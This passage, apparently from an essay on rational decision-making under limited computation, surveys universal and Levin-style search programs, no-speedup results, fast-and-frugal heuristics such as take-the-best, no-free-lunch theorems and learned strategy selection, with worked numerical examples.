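In the theorem's comparison, the universal program scores much higher, 0.5525 against 0.25, but most of that gain comes from the hardware. On the original machine, it scores about a third less than the program designed for that deadline. Among agents with equal hardware and a stable kind of deadline, competition would therefore favour the program designed for the deadline and push reasoners away from the universal one. The universal program does better when the time pressure changes. If the deadline became a fixed 12 seconds, the universal program would finish r3 on the original machine after 11 seconds and score 0.7, while r1 and r2 would still score 0.5.

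"Universal" also has a narrow meaning here. The program works under any deadline or penalty for delay, but only for a single task, such as sorting mail, and only if the ranking of the possible actions stays the same.

### When the universal program should stop

If a signal marks the deadline, as when the next letter reaches the sorter, the universal program can run until the signal and then act on its best result. Russell and Subramanian prove that it needs nothing besides the signal to be optimal in the relaxed sense. If every second of thinking reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, there is no signal, so someone has to give the program an aspiration level at which to stop.

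Suppose each second of running time subtracts 0.05 from the value of the result. On the original machine the best choice is r3, with a net value of 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, so the right aspiration level is 0.7. The universal program on the faster machine reaches that level after 2.75 seconds, for a net value of about 0.56. Without the aspiration level, it would go on to the 16-second deadline, run r3 again for the same answer, and continue like that forever. If each second subtracts 0.15 instead, no procedure on the original machine is worth its running time, so the aspiration level should be zero and the program should act at once.

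Simon's satisficing agent adjusts its own aspiration level, but someone else has to set the level for Russell and Subramanian's program, and to do so they must know what the best program for that time cost would achieve. The universal program was meant largely to remove the need for that knowledge. An agent could estimate the VOC after each run and stop when it was no longer positive, but it would then be valuing computations one decision at a time again. Russell and Subramanian leave aside deadlines that come without warning, such as when a scientist keeps improving a paper that a competitor may publish first.

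### Searching through every program

The universal program also depends on someone to supply a good program for each deadline. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method that finds its own programs for any problem whose answers are easy to check. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) calls these search problems and gives factoring as an example. Finding two numbers whose product is a given 500-digit number may be very hard, but anyone who has the two numbers can check them by multiplying.

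Levin search runs every possible program at once and checks whatever each one produces. It gives a program that is l bits long a share 2^(−l) of the total time, so a 10-bit program gets one step in 1,024. (With a suitable code for programs, the shares add up to no more than one.) Suppose some program p solves the problem in T steps, including the check. Since p gets one step in 2^l, the search finishes after at most

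2^l × T

steps. Nobody needs to know p beforehand. And the factor 2^l depends only on the length of p, so it doesn't grow when the same program has to solve larger and larger cases. In this sense Levin search is as fast as the best program for every search problem, up to a constant.

Problems whose answers are hard to check need a different method. The obvious way to check a product of two large matrices, for example, is to multiply them again. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces the check with a proof. His algorithm starts from any correct program for the problem, however slow, or from a formal specification, and divides the machine's time among three processes.

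- One process, with 10% of the time, goes through all possible formal proofs. Whenever a proof establishes that some program gives the same answers as the original within a stated time bound, the process adds that program to a list.
- Another, also with 10%, works out what each listed time bound comes to for the input at hand.
- The third, with 80%, runs the program that currently has the lowest bound. It allows one step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time, until a run finishes.

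For every program p that provably solves the problem within a provable time bound t_p(x) on input x, Hutter shows that the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

The factor of 5 arises because the third process's restarts can use up to four times as many steps as the bound, and the process gets only four-fifths of the machine's time. The constants d_p and c_p depend on the program p but not on the input, so c_p stops mattering for large enough inputs. The time needed to compute a bound is usually tiny compared with the bound, which leaves only the factor of 5.

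The most ambitious version of the single-program position is a short algorithm that, given any well-defined problem, comes within a factor of 5 of the fastest provable solution once the inputs are large enough. Requiring a well-defined problem excludes a lot. Hutter says the theorem is no help with poorly specified problems, and deciding which house to buy is one of those.

### How large the constants are

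The factor in Levin's bound doubles with every bit of program length. If a 20-bit program solves a problem in one second, Levin search may take 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days. If the program is 40 bits long, the length of five characters of ordinary text, the search may take about 35,000 years.

Hutter's additive constant is larger still. By his estimate, c_p is at least proportional to 2^(L+1), where L is the length in bits of the shortest proof that p is correct and fast. A proof of 1,000 bits would fit on one line of a page, but 2^1001 is more than 10^301. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and warns that the usual notation for ignoring constants can mislead badly, since it treats 10^42 as equivalent to 1. If the agent has to solve the same problem for many inputs, it pays c_p only once, but no physical machine could pay it even once. (He also notes that Levin search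 has solved some difficult machine-learning problems when its users handled it with care, and hopes that better theorem-provers could do the same for his algorithm.)

Levin himself doubts that the constants have to be huge. He points out in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Evolution never trained people's ancestors on such problems, so he concludes that people must have "some quite efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms built-in." To have small constants, an algorithm like his would need a programming language that wastes almost no bits, since each wasted bit doubles the time. He suspects that brains have something like such a language, because people largely agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, but he admits that this is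 only a feeling. The formal question is open even for a single problem. Nobody knows whether every algorithm for colouring the points of a network with three colours, so that no two linked points match, can be sped up tenfold on some infinite set of networks.

If Levin is right, people already share one general method, and this would be the best evidence for the single-program position. But accumulated results could also explain his example, as he partly acknowledges when he calls such proofs the collective achievements of many minds absorbed in a huge number of papers. An earlier theorem that lets a mathematician state a proof in ten fewer bits shortens a search of Levin's kind by a factor of about a thousand. A community with several centuries of such results could therefore prove astonishing things using an ordinary search method.

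*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) gives a reason to prefer this second explanation. The preprint studies searches for a short program that generates a given sequence of numbers, where the searcher learns about each candidate only from a score, such as how much of the sequence it reproduces. Levin search and evolutionary methods both work this way. Silva proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of structure built into the search can at most halve the number of candidates left to score. In one setting, where the searcher picks from a catalogue of 53 operations, the bits of built-in structure plus the logarithm of the number of candidates left to score must come to at least 0.995 times the length of the shortest program, less a small correction. These limits apply to the worst case, and easier sequences can give the searcher hints along the way.

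In one of Silva's examples, a program doubles a number k times and subtracts either 0 or 1 after each doubling. The searcher must find which one it subtracts each time. Every wrong combination scores zero, so a search by score needs about 2^(k−1) attempts on average, or about 550 billion when k is 40. Someone who knows how the program works can recover all 40 choices from the first number in the sequence, with a little arithmetic for each.

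Silva also built a search engine that infers part of a program's structure directly. It found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences, but many were duplicates, and it succeeded on 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences. One of these was a chaotic pattern called Rule 30, whose first 500 terms can be generated by a 74.5-bit program. At a billionth of a second per program, Levin's bound on the time to find that program is about 850,000 years. The engine's method for inferring structure is fast because it can reach only certain kinds of program. Silva proves that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe, any method that avoids long searches must miss some short, fast programs.

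Reasoners who can't wait 850,000 years therefore have to get their speed from built-in structure that suits their problems. Two reasoners could run the same search and still have little in common if their built-in structure differed.

### Problems with no fastest program

The single-program position also assumes that there is a best program to match. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no best program. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on a blog about computational complexity, describes a problem where, if any program solves it in t steps, another solves it in log t steps on all but finitely many inputs. Where the first program takes 10^300 steps, the second takes about a thousand. The same result applies to the second program, so there is always a faster one.

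The proof constructs a problem whose obvious solution involves many subcomputations, some of which take far longer than others. Van Emde Boas explains in the 1975 survey *Ten Years of Speedup* that the longest ones contribute only a finite amount of information. A longer program can store that information in a table and skip those subcomputations, and an even longer program can skip more. But no general procedure turns a slow program for such a problem into a faster one, because nobody can tell in advance how large the table has to be.

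Blum's theorem doesn't affect strict bounded optimality, because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs and one of them must be the best, although the best program may be different on a machine with room for a larger table. The theorem does affect the relaxed version. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for an ordinary computing problem, a program is optimal in the relaxed sense exactly when its worst-case running time is the best possible up to a constant factor, and no program for Blum's problems meets that condition. Hutter avoids the theorem by considering only programs that can be proved correct and fast, so "fastest" in his result means fastest among those programs.

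This may matter little in practice. Blum also showed that some problems allow no large speedup, and the problems that do allow one were built to have that property. Van Emde Boas thinks it highly unlikely that any of them corresponds to an interesting mathematical theory.

A weaker effect does occur in natural problems, and it matters more for convergence. One such problem involves regular expressions, the patterns that text editors use for searching. The task is to decide whether a pattern, written in a slightly extended notation, leaves any string unmatched. For every program that does this correctly, another correct program needs very little memory on infinitely many patterns where the first needs an exponential amount. The proof constructs the new program by adding a shortcut to the old one. The new program recognises a family of easy cases by their opening symbols, answers those at once,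 and runs the old program on everything else. For problems like this, there is always another special case worth adding, but a real machine's memory limits how many it can hold.

### Agreement up to a constant

There may be many optimal programs, and they needn't resemble each other. Hutter discusses two variants of Levin search. SIMPLE gives every second step to the first program on its list, every second remaining step to the next program, and so on. SEARCH works in phases, and in each phase it runs shorter programs for longer. Since SIMPLE runs every program, including SEARCH, it is slower than SEARCH by at most a constant factor. The same is true of any two methods that give every possible program a fixed share of their time, whatever order they try the programs in.

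Suppose two reasoners both use Levin search but write their programs in different languages. A program that solves some problem in a second takes 20 bits in one language and 60 in the other. The first reasoner is sure of an answer within about 12 days, while the second may need 36 billion years. Their time bounds differ by a constant factor of 2^40. On another problem, the second reasoner might have the advantage. An observer who watched them for a century would see two specialists, each solving certain problems quickly and failing to solve the rest.

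Russell and Subramanian's factor of four is different, because a designer can make up for it by buying a faster computer. They say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program unless k were enormous. But their construction achieves the small factor by assuming that a good program for each deadline is already available, and finding those programs is the hard part. Levin and Hutter leave out no such step, but the constants in their methods are too large for any reasoner. The two Levin searchers would behave alike on problems they could actually finish only if their languages gave short codes to the same programs, which Levin's theorem doesn't require.

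## A toolbox of fixed heuristics

If fast reasoning depends on built-in structure that suits the problem, a mind that faces many kinds of problem may need many such structures. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, the psychologists Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) think the human mind has them. They call this collection of specialised procedures the adaptive toolbox, and compare the mind to a mechanic who uses a particular wrench or gauge for each job. They don't think there is a single general-purpose tool for all reasoning, of the kind Leibniz dreamed a universal language would provide.

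One of their examples is a decision tree for sorting heart-attack patients into high and low risk. The doctor first checks systolic blood pressure, and a patient whose reading is below 91 is high risk. Otherwise she checks the patient's age, and a patient under 62.5 is low risk. If the patient is older, she checks for a racing heartbeat and classifies the patient as high risk if there is one and low risk if there isn't. The tree uses few of the measurements that hospitals take, yet it classifies patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods. The doctor stops as soon as she can classify the patient, without estimating whether another test would be worth the delay.

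Todd and Gigerenzer reject the rule of searching until the costs outweigh the benefits. They argue that working out these costs and benefits can take more knowledge and computation than the perfectly rational agent of standard theory needs. They also doubt that people can always measure their reasons on a single scale, as the VOC formula requires. Someone who has to choose between a friendship and a promotion may have no way to measure one against the other, and may do best to base the decision on one good reason.

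Their alternative is ecological rationality, the degree to which a heuristic fits the structure of the environment where the agent uses it. They measure the fit by how accurate, fast and frugal (needing little information) the heuristic is in that environment.

This approach resembles bounded optimality, because Russell and Subramanian also judge a program by its results in an environment, whether or not it weighs pros and cons as it runs. But Todd and Gigerenzer think that in many real situations nobody could identify an optimal strategy, so they compare a heuristic only with actual competing strategies.

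### How take-the-best works

The best-known tool in the box is take-the-best, a model of how people judge which of two things is greater, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The person relies on cues, which are yes-or-no facts that tend to go with a larger population. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, break the heuristic into three rules:

1. Search rule: look up the cues in order of their validity.
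2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Decision rule: infer that the city with the positive value on that cue is larger.

A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs where it gives any answer. Suppose someone knows of 20 pairs in which exactly one city has a top-division football team, and in 17 of them that city is the larger one. The validity of the football cue is then 17/20, or 0.85. Here are four cues, with invented values, for two cities:

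| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat of regional government | 0.90 | No | No |
| Top-division football team | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| University | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| Airport | 0.70 | No | Yes |

She starts with regional government, which doesn't separate the cities, so she goes on to football. City A has a team and City B doesn't, so she stops and answers City A without looking up the university or the airport.

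Someone who counted all the cues equally would choose City B, by two to one. If the cues were independent, B would also be slightly more likely to be the larger city, with a probability of about 55%. The cue favouring A has a validity of 0.85, or odds of about 5.7 to 1. The university and airport cues favour B at odds of 3 to 1 and 2.3 to 1, and because independent odds multiply, their combined odds are 7 to 1.

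If the two later validities were 0.70 and 0.60, their combined odds would be only 3.5 to 1, and looking them up could not change the answer. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a proof that take-the-best is optimal when the cues are independent and each one outweighs all the later ones combined. City A would also be the better answer if nearly every city with a university also had an airport, because the airport would then add little information. So whether she was right to stop at football depends on facts about cities that she never checked.

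A person can also replace any of the three rules. One variant stops only when two cues point to the same city, which suits someone who knows little about the validities and can look up cues with little effort. In the example, she would go through all four cues and answer City B. With the *Minimalist* heuristic, which changes only the search order and makes it random, she would answer City A one time in three.

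The toolbox view needs a few rules to cover many situations, and swapping parts makes this possible. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that a mind would need an unworkable number of heuristics if every slightly different environment required its own. They answer that simple heuristics contain too little detail to match any one environment closely, so they keep working when the environment changes somewhat.

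### Take-the-best against regression

In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 real datasets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate and which of two houses sold for more. They compared it with methods including equal weighting, which counts the cues in favour of each option, and multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits the data, allowing for overlap between cues.

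The researchers scored each method on the data it had learned from (fitting) and on data they had held back (prediction). Todd and Gigerenzer report the averages:

| Method | Cues used | Correct when fitting | Correct when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weighting | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

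Regression fitted the known data best, but its accuracy fell nine percentage points on new data, while that of each other method fell four. Take-the-best predicted the new data most accurately and used less than a third of the cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently predicted that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

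The lead over regression is only three points, though, and it depends on how much data the methods have. Parpart, Jones and Love returned to the same datasets in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). With house prices, take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 comparisons between houses, but regression won when both learned from 100. They also note that the original study reduced every measurement to "above the median" or "below the median". Regression therefore could not use the actual sizes of the differences.

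In 2003, Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger methods on the city problem, including a neural network and programs that learn decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat them when up to 40% of the cities were available for learning, and did worse when more were available. But they had tested the methods on all the cities, including the ones used for learning, which favours methods that fit known data closely. When Brighton tested them only on new cities in 2006, take-the-best predicted better than every other method at every sample size.

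One of Brighton's comparisons helps explain why. He kept the stopping and decision rules of take-the-best but replaced its search rule with one that accounts for overlap between cues when ordering them. This "greedy" version uses more of the information in the data but predicted only about as well as the complex methods. So the advantage of take-the-best on this problem came from ignoring real overlap between the cues.

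### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians explain results like these by splitting a method's average squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average answer over all the samples it might have seen. Variance is how much the answer changes from sample to sample. Noise is the variation that no method can predict.

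For example, a bakery chain opens a new branch and has to forecast how many loaves it will sell in a day. The chain's branches average 200. The new branch's true average is 210, though nobody knows that yet, and its daily sales have a standard deviation of 20 (a variance of 400). One manager ignores the branch's records and always forecasts 200. His forecast has a squared bias of 10² = 100 and no variance. Another manager forecasts the average of the days recorded so far. Her forecast has no bias, but after two days its variance is 400/2 = 200.

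The manager who ignores the records therefore forecasts better at first, with a squared error of 100 against her 200 (leaving out the noise, which is the same for both). After four days they are level, and after ten days her variance has fallen to 40 and she forecasts much better than he does. He would have his early advantage even if averaging the records took no time, so it doesn't come from saving effort.

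Gigerenzer and Brighton distinguish two reasons for using a heuristic. The usual reason is the accuracy-effort trade-off, in which the agent accepts a worse answer to save time or work. An agent that follows the VOC rule uses heuristics for this reason. The other reason is the less-is-more effect, in which using more information or computation makes the answer worse, even if the extra takes no time or effort. They expect such effects mainly when observations are few or noisy, because variance then makes up most of the error.

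Professionals also use simple rules, sometimes with good results. Many retail managers treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase, and in one study this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than an elaborate statistical model. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) think the rule probably has high bias, but it requires estimating only one number.

Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for work on optimal investment portfolios, divided his own retirement savings equally among the available funds. DeMiguel and colleagues later compared equal division with 14 optimising methods, each of which used ten years of stock data. Equal division ranked first on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another. It requires no estimates from the data, so its allocation has no variance, but some of the optimising methods still beat it on the second measure.

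### Extreme settings of one method

In the bakery, however, neither manager did as well as possible. A third manager could take a weighted average of the chain's figure and the branch's own records. With the best weights, her squared error is lower than both of theirs however many days she has:

| Days recorded | Chain average only | Branch records only | Best mixture | Weight on branch records in the mixture |
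|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 67 | 33% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 29 | 71% |

Parpart and colleagues make this objection to the less-is-more claim. They start from ridge regression, a variant of ordinary regression that chooses the cue weights to minimise

(squared error on the data) + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. Raising θ pulls the weights toward zero and makes them depend less on the particular sample. The penalty works mathematically like a Bayesian prior, which is what a reasoner believes before seeing the data. Here the prior is that the weights are probably small, and a larger θ means a stronger belief.

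Parpart and colleagues also assume that the reasoner already knows which way each cue points, for example that having a university never suggests a city is smaller. As the prior becomes stronger, all the weights shrink and the data have less effect on their relative sizes. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, the weights become equal relative to one another. Comparisons between cities depend only on the weights' relative sizes, so the method becomes equal weighting.

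Take-the-best requires a second model, which penalizes only the weights that capture overlap between cues, so when the penalty is infinitely strong, each cue counts according to its validity alone. If the model then chooses using only the cue that gives the strongest signal, it always makes the same choice as take-the-best.

Parpart and colleagues tested many strengths of prior on the 20 datasets. In the first model, an intermediate strength predicted best on every dataset, whether the model learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. In the second model, take-the-best beat ordinary regression on 18 of the 20 datasets when there were 10 or 20 comparisons to learn from. But intermediate strengths usually did better still. (The main text claims this for all 20 datasets, while the appendix says "usually" for take-the-best.)

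When the direction of each cue was known in advance, even the version of the first model with almost no prior predicted better than equal weighting. Some of regression's poor performance in small samples therefore comes from getting a cue's direction wrong, for example by concluding from ten unrepresentative pairs of cities that having an airport is a sign of a small city.

These results fit with the earlier point that a free computation can't hurt an agent who can ignore the result. Ordinary regression takes the sample at face value, however small it is. More information can harm a reasoner who uses it that way, but not one whose prior is right. The less-is-more effects hold in comparisons with ordinary regression, but they don't show that discarding information is better than using it well.

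It's less clear that people or machines could use the better method. The third manager's weights depend on how far the branch's true average is from the chain's. She doesn't know this, though she could estimate it from how much the other branches vary. Parpart and colleagues likewise chose the strength of prior that predicted best on the test data, but a reasoner would have to choose it beforehand. They also allow that the intermediate models may take too much computation for a brain, which might then use heuristics as approximations that need less. In that case people would be giving up accuracy to save effort after all, as the VOC rule supposes.

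Parpart and colleagues explicitly argue about what it would be best to compute and leave aside how an agent could compute it. Their argument therefore supports a shared standard more than a shared method. Their single family of models is also not quite a single method, because moving from equal weighting to take-the-best means changing the decision rule as well as the prior.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

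The no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results from the 1990s about methods of learning and search, seem to prove Todd and Gigerenzer right about universal tools. For example, imagine a forecaster who learns whether it rained on each of two days and then predicts whether it will rain on the third. There are eight possible three-day records, and each pair of opening days begins two of them, one with a wet third day and one with a dry third day. Whatever she predicts for each pair, she is right in four of the eight records, and so is a rival who always predicts the opposite. If all eight records are equally likely, no forecasting method is better than any other.

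A defender of the toolbox can take this as support. A method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on the rest, so success depends on having a method that suits the problems at hand.

But the averages are equal only if all the records are equally likely, which means assuming that past weather carries no information about future weather. Suppose instead that the weather is always either steady or alternating, so only four records can occur: wet-wet-wet, dry-dry-dry, wet-dry-wet and dry-wet-dry. Predicting that the third day will match the first is then always right, and predicting the opposite is always wrong. The theorems therefore leave open whether one method is best across all the problems that reasoners actually meet.

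Search methods can tie even when the set of problems doesn't include every possibility. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) states that when every problem in a finite set counts equally, all search methods tie if and only if shuffling the values of any problem in the set gives a problem that is also in the set. For example, if a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes and a searcher may open two, every order of opening finds it two times in three. If the prize is never in the right-hand box but is equally likely to be in either of the others, the set no longer contains all the shuffles. A searcher who opens the other two boxes always finds the prize, while one who starts on the right finds it half the time.

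Real problems have structure that shuffling would destroy. A city with an airport is more likely to have a large population, but that would no longer hold if someone reassigned the populations at random. The tie also disappears if problems with short descriptions are more likely than problems with long ones. Levin search similarly favors short programs by giving them more time.

The theorems apply to selectors as well as tools. Suppose the weather forecaster has two tools, one that predicts no change from the day before and one that predicts a change. Her selector checks which tool would have been right about the second day and uses it for the third. She is right in four of the eight records, and so is a forecaster who always picks the tool that failed. Wolpert (2020) makes the same point about choosing among algorithms by their results on held-out data. Without an assumption about which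 problems occur, picking the algorithm with the worst results works as well as picking the one with the best.

In the world of steady and alternating weather, the sensible selector is always right, but so is the single rule "same as the first day", which makes the same predictions. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer a toolbox with a selector to one general method, and both need an environment that suits them.

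### What picks the tool

A person with a toolbox of heuristics needs a way to choose among them, because they can give different answers. Take-the-best gave City A, while equal weighting and the two-cue stopping rule both gave City B. In 2000, Todd and Gigerenzer listed this choice as a problem they had not yet addressed. They did not want to solve it with another calculation of costs and benefits, and they hoped that designing heuristics for particular tasks would leave few to choose from.

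By 2009, Gigerenzer and Brighton had three partial answers to how people choose a heuristic: memory, feedback and the structure of the environment. Their example for memory is a visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 betting on a match between Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo. If she has heard only of Roddick, she can use the recognition heuristic and bet on him. If she has heard of both but recalls nothing else, she can bet on the player whose name came to mind faster. If she recalls facts about both, she can also use take-the-best, and experiments suggest that most people who recall such facts switch to heuristics that use them.

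When she knows only one name, her memory determines which of these tools she uses, because only one is available. But when she knows more about the players, she has at least two, and her memory doesn't determine which she should use. This account also predicts that equally capable people will use different tools on the same problem because they remember different things.

People can also learn from feedback which heuristic to use. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) models how people might discover heuristics in the first place.

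Some of the evidence about the environment comes from an experiment with Swiss cities, which Pohl reported in 2006. Recognising a city's name is a good guide to its population (validity 0.86) but barely better than chance for judging its distance from Interlaken (0.51). In the experiment, 89% of participants relied on recognition when judging population, compared with 54% when judging distance. People did adjust to the environment, but about half still used the heuristic where it gave them almost no help.

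A reasoner who could see the structure of her environment might still pick the wrong heuristic. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment that should have suited take-the-best, with uncorrelated cues that fell steeply in importance. Take-the-best had no bias there, but a greedy version of it still predicted better because its variance was lower. In a second environment, where every cue was related to the right answer as strongly as possible, take-the-best predicted better. To choose well between the two versions, a reasoner would need to know how much each one's answers varied with the sample, which depends on the amount of data as well as the environment.

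Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that using the recognition heuristic involves two steps. The person first notices that she recognises only one of the options, and then evaluates whether recognition is a good guide to the question. The first step is an ordinary trigger for a fixed heuristic, but the second is a judgment about the heuristic, which none of the ten heuristics they list for the human toolbox provides. If she evaluates recognition one way for cities and another way for tennis players, she faces the selection problem again, because she has to choose between those ways of evaluating. If she uses the same process for both, she has a general method for choosing among her tools.

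## A selector learned from experience

A general method for choosing among tools could use each tool's results on earlier problems to predict how well that tool will do on the next one, so the reasoner wouldn't have to work out every tool's benefits and drawbacks each time. On this view, people think with a collection of heuristics, as Todd and Gigerenzer hold, but one general part of the mind picks among them. That part relies on a compiled policy, a quick mapping from situations to responses that the agent learned earlier and uses in place of explicit calculation.

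### Choosing a solver for each problem

Computer scientists have studied this arrangement since 1976, when John Rice described algorithm selection as finding a mapping from a problem's features to the algorithm that should solve it. He already thought the features were the hard part. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) quotes him calling them "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of the problem.

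Much of the practical work is on satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT solver takes a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that meet all of them. No single solver is fastest on every problem, as *GraphBench* (2025) explains. A selector therefore measures features of the problem, such as the number of variables and conditions, or how a solver behaves in a brief trial run. A model trained on earlier problems then predicts each solver's running time, and the selector runs the solver predicted to be fastest.

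Predicting running times is more useful than predicting which solver will be fastest. Suppose solver A takes 10 seconds on each of 90 easy problems and 1,000 seconds on each of 10 hard ones, while solver B takes 60 seconds on every problem.

| Policy | Average time per problem |
|---|---|
| Always A | 109 seconds |
| Always B | 60 seconds |
| Always the faster solver | 15 seconds |
| Selector that picks wrongly on five easy problems | 17.5 seconds |
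| Selector that picks wrongly on five hard problems | 62 seconds |

Both selectors are right 95% of the time, but one performs almost as well as perfect selection and the other does worse than always using B. *Probe-Based Routing for Join Optimizer Selection* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in databases, where one slow choice can take up a large share of the total time even when most choices are correct. Researchers often report a selector's performance as the share of the gap it closes between the best single solver and perfect selection. Here the gap runs from 60 seconds to 15, and the better selector closes 94% of it.

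Even perfect selection can do no better than the best solver available. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) used an automated search to find SAT problems that were hard for a portfolio of three solvers, and one of them took the portfolio 12.0 seconds. A fourth solver, march, solved the two hardest problems the search found in 0.63 and 0.42 seconds. But when march was added to the portfolio, a new search against all four solvers found problems that were hard for march too.

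Automated machine learning works in a similar way. Its tools choose which learning algorithm to train on a dataset. One tool, auto-sklearn, first tries the algorithms that did well on earlier datasets. Another, ML-Plan, uses the dataset and its results so far to decide when to stop searching for new candidates and re-examine the best ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues regard both as metareasoning, but they doubt that existing tools do it in a provably optimal way.

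### Predicting what a strategy will pay

People may choose among mental strategies in much the same way, according to Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*. Their model has four steps:

1. The person notices some features of the problem. In a choice between gambles, these might be the number of options and the range of payoffs.
2. For each strategy she knows, she predicts the reward it will bring and the time it will take. Each prediction is a weighted combination of the features.
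3. She subtracts the cost of the time from the reward.
4. She uses the strategy with the highest result, sees what it earned and how long it took, and adjusts her weights.

The third step is a learned approximation to the VOC:

predicted VOC = predicted reward − γ × predicted time

Here γ is the value of a unit of her time, which she estimates from how much she has been earning. Suppose she has been earning 1 cent per second. For one gamble, she predicts that a quick heuristic will bring 60 cents in 5 seconds and a full calculation 80 cents in 40 seconds. After the cost of her time, the heuristic is worth 55 cents and the calculation 40 cents, so she uses the heuristic. If the rewards were ten times larger, the heuristic would be worth $5.95 and the calculation $7.60, so she would use the calculation.

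Someone who always used the strategy that looked best might never discover that another one was better. In the model, the reasoner therefore draws one plausible set of weights for each strategy at random from her current beliefs, and chooses as if those weights were correct. If she has seldom tried a strategy, its plausible weights vary widely, so it sometimes looks best and she tries it again. Statisticians call this procedure Thompson sampling.

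The predictions need little computation. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a small neural network could make them, and that a brain might choose a strategy this way in a fraction of a second.

### Sorting lists by two methods

To test the model, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people recruited online two methods of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort sweeps back and forth through the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones. In pilot studies with 200 other people, they had measured how long each comparison and each move took. These measurements imply very different times for a list of 64 numbers, if each swap counts as one move:

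| List of 64 numbers | Cocktail sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Already sorted | 32 seconds | 7 minutes |
| In reverse order | 17 minutes | 7 minutes |

Participants practised sorting 11 lists of at most 32 numbers, using the methods the instructions specified. They then said which method they would choose for each of 18 new lists, without sorting any of them. The long lists in this set had 49 to 64 numbers. To do well, participants had to predict how each method would perform on lists unlike those they had seen.

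The participants mostly chose the faster method. They chose merge sort for 82% of the long lists in nearly reverse order, where it was faster. They chose it for only 30% of the long lists and 27% of the short lists where cocktail sort was faster. 83% of the participants chose merge sort more often when it was the better method than when it was the worse one.

Lieder and Griffiths compared their model with three earlier models of how people learn to choose strategies. Two of them, SSL and RELACS, learn which strategy works best on average and ignore differences between problems. Cocktail sort was faster on most of the practice lists, so these two models learned to favor it even on lists where it was slower. The third, SCADS, learns to associate strategies with types of problem, but the modeler has to specify the types. Lieder and Griffiths's model reproduced people's pattern of choices in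 70.5% of simulations. A version of SCADS that counted time costs and used problem types designed for this experiment did so in 59%. No other version of the three earlier models reproduced the pattern reliably.

Lieder and Griffiths had simulated many possible experiments and picked one that separated the models well without taking too long. This is a fair way to compare the models, but it doesn't show how often the rivals would fail in everyday life. Lieder and Griffiths had earlier found, in *When to use which heuristic* (2015), that SSL and RELACS can explain how people adapt when all their problems are of one type. These simpler models fail when types are mixed and people switch strategies from one problem to the next. The new model doesn't fully explain the experiment's results either, because people chose better than it predicted.

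The 2017 paper also applies the model to an experiment that John Payne and colleagues published in 1988. People chose between gambles, sometimes within 15 seconds and sometimes without a time limit. They relied more on quick heuristics when time was short, and also when one outcome was far more probable than the rest. They switched strategies from problem to problem without any feedback. Lieder and Griffiths trained their model on 1,440 randomly generated problems, with ten strategies to choose from and five features to base the choice on, and then simulated the experiment. The model switched strategies in both the ways people did, while SCADS settled on one strategy during training and never switched.

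Removing parts of the model showed that only the problem features were necessary in both tasks. In the sorting task, the model also needed to weigh reward against time. In the gambling task, it also needed exploration, but it did well enough without subtracting a penalty for time. These two tests are therefore stronger evidence that people choose strategies by the features of the problem than that they estimate the VOC.

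The model also predicts that, with experience, people will drop computations that aren't worth the effort and do more of those that are. Lieder and Griffiths report that three further experiments supported the model's distinctive predictions.

### Learning what each computation is worth

In these tests, people choose a strategy once and then carry it out. A selector could also decide after every step of thinking what to compute next. The same theory covers both cases because, as *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* points out, an agent can treat a whole strategy as one long computation. But choosing every step well is much harder. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* mentions that finding the best strategies took so much computation that a founder of the field eventually gave up the approach.

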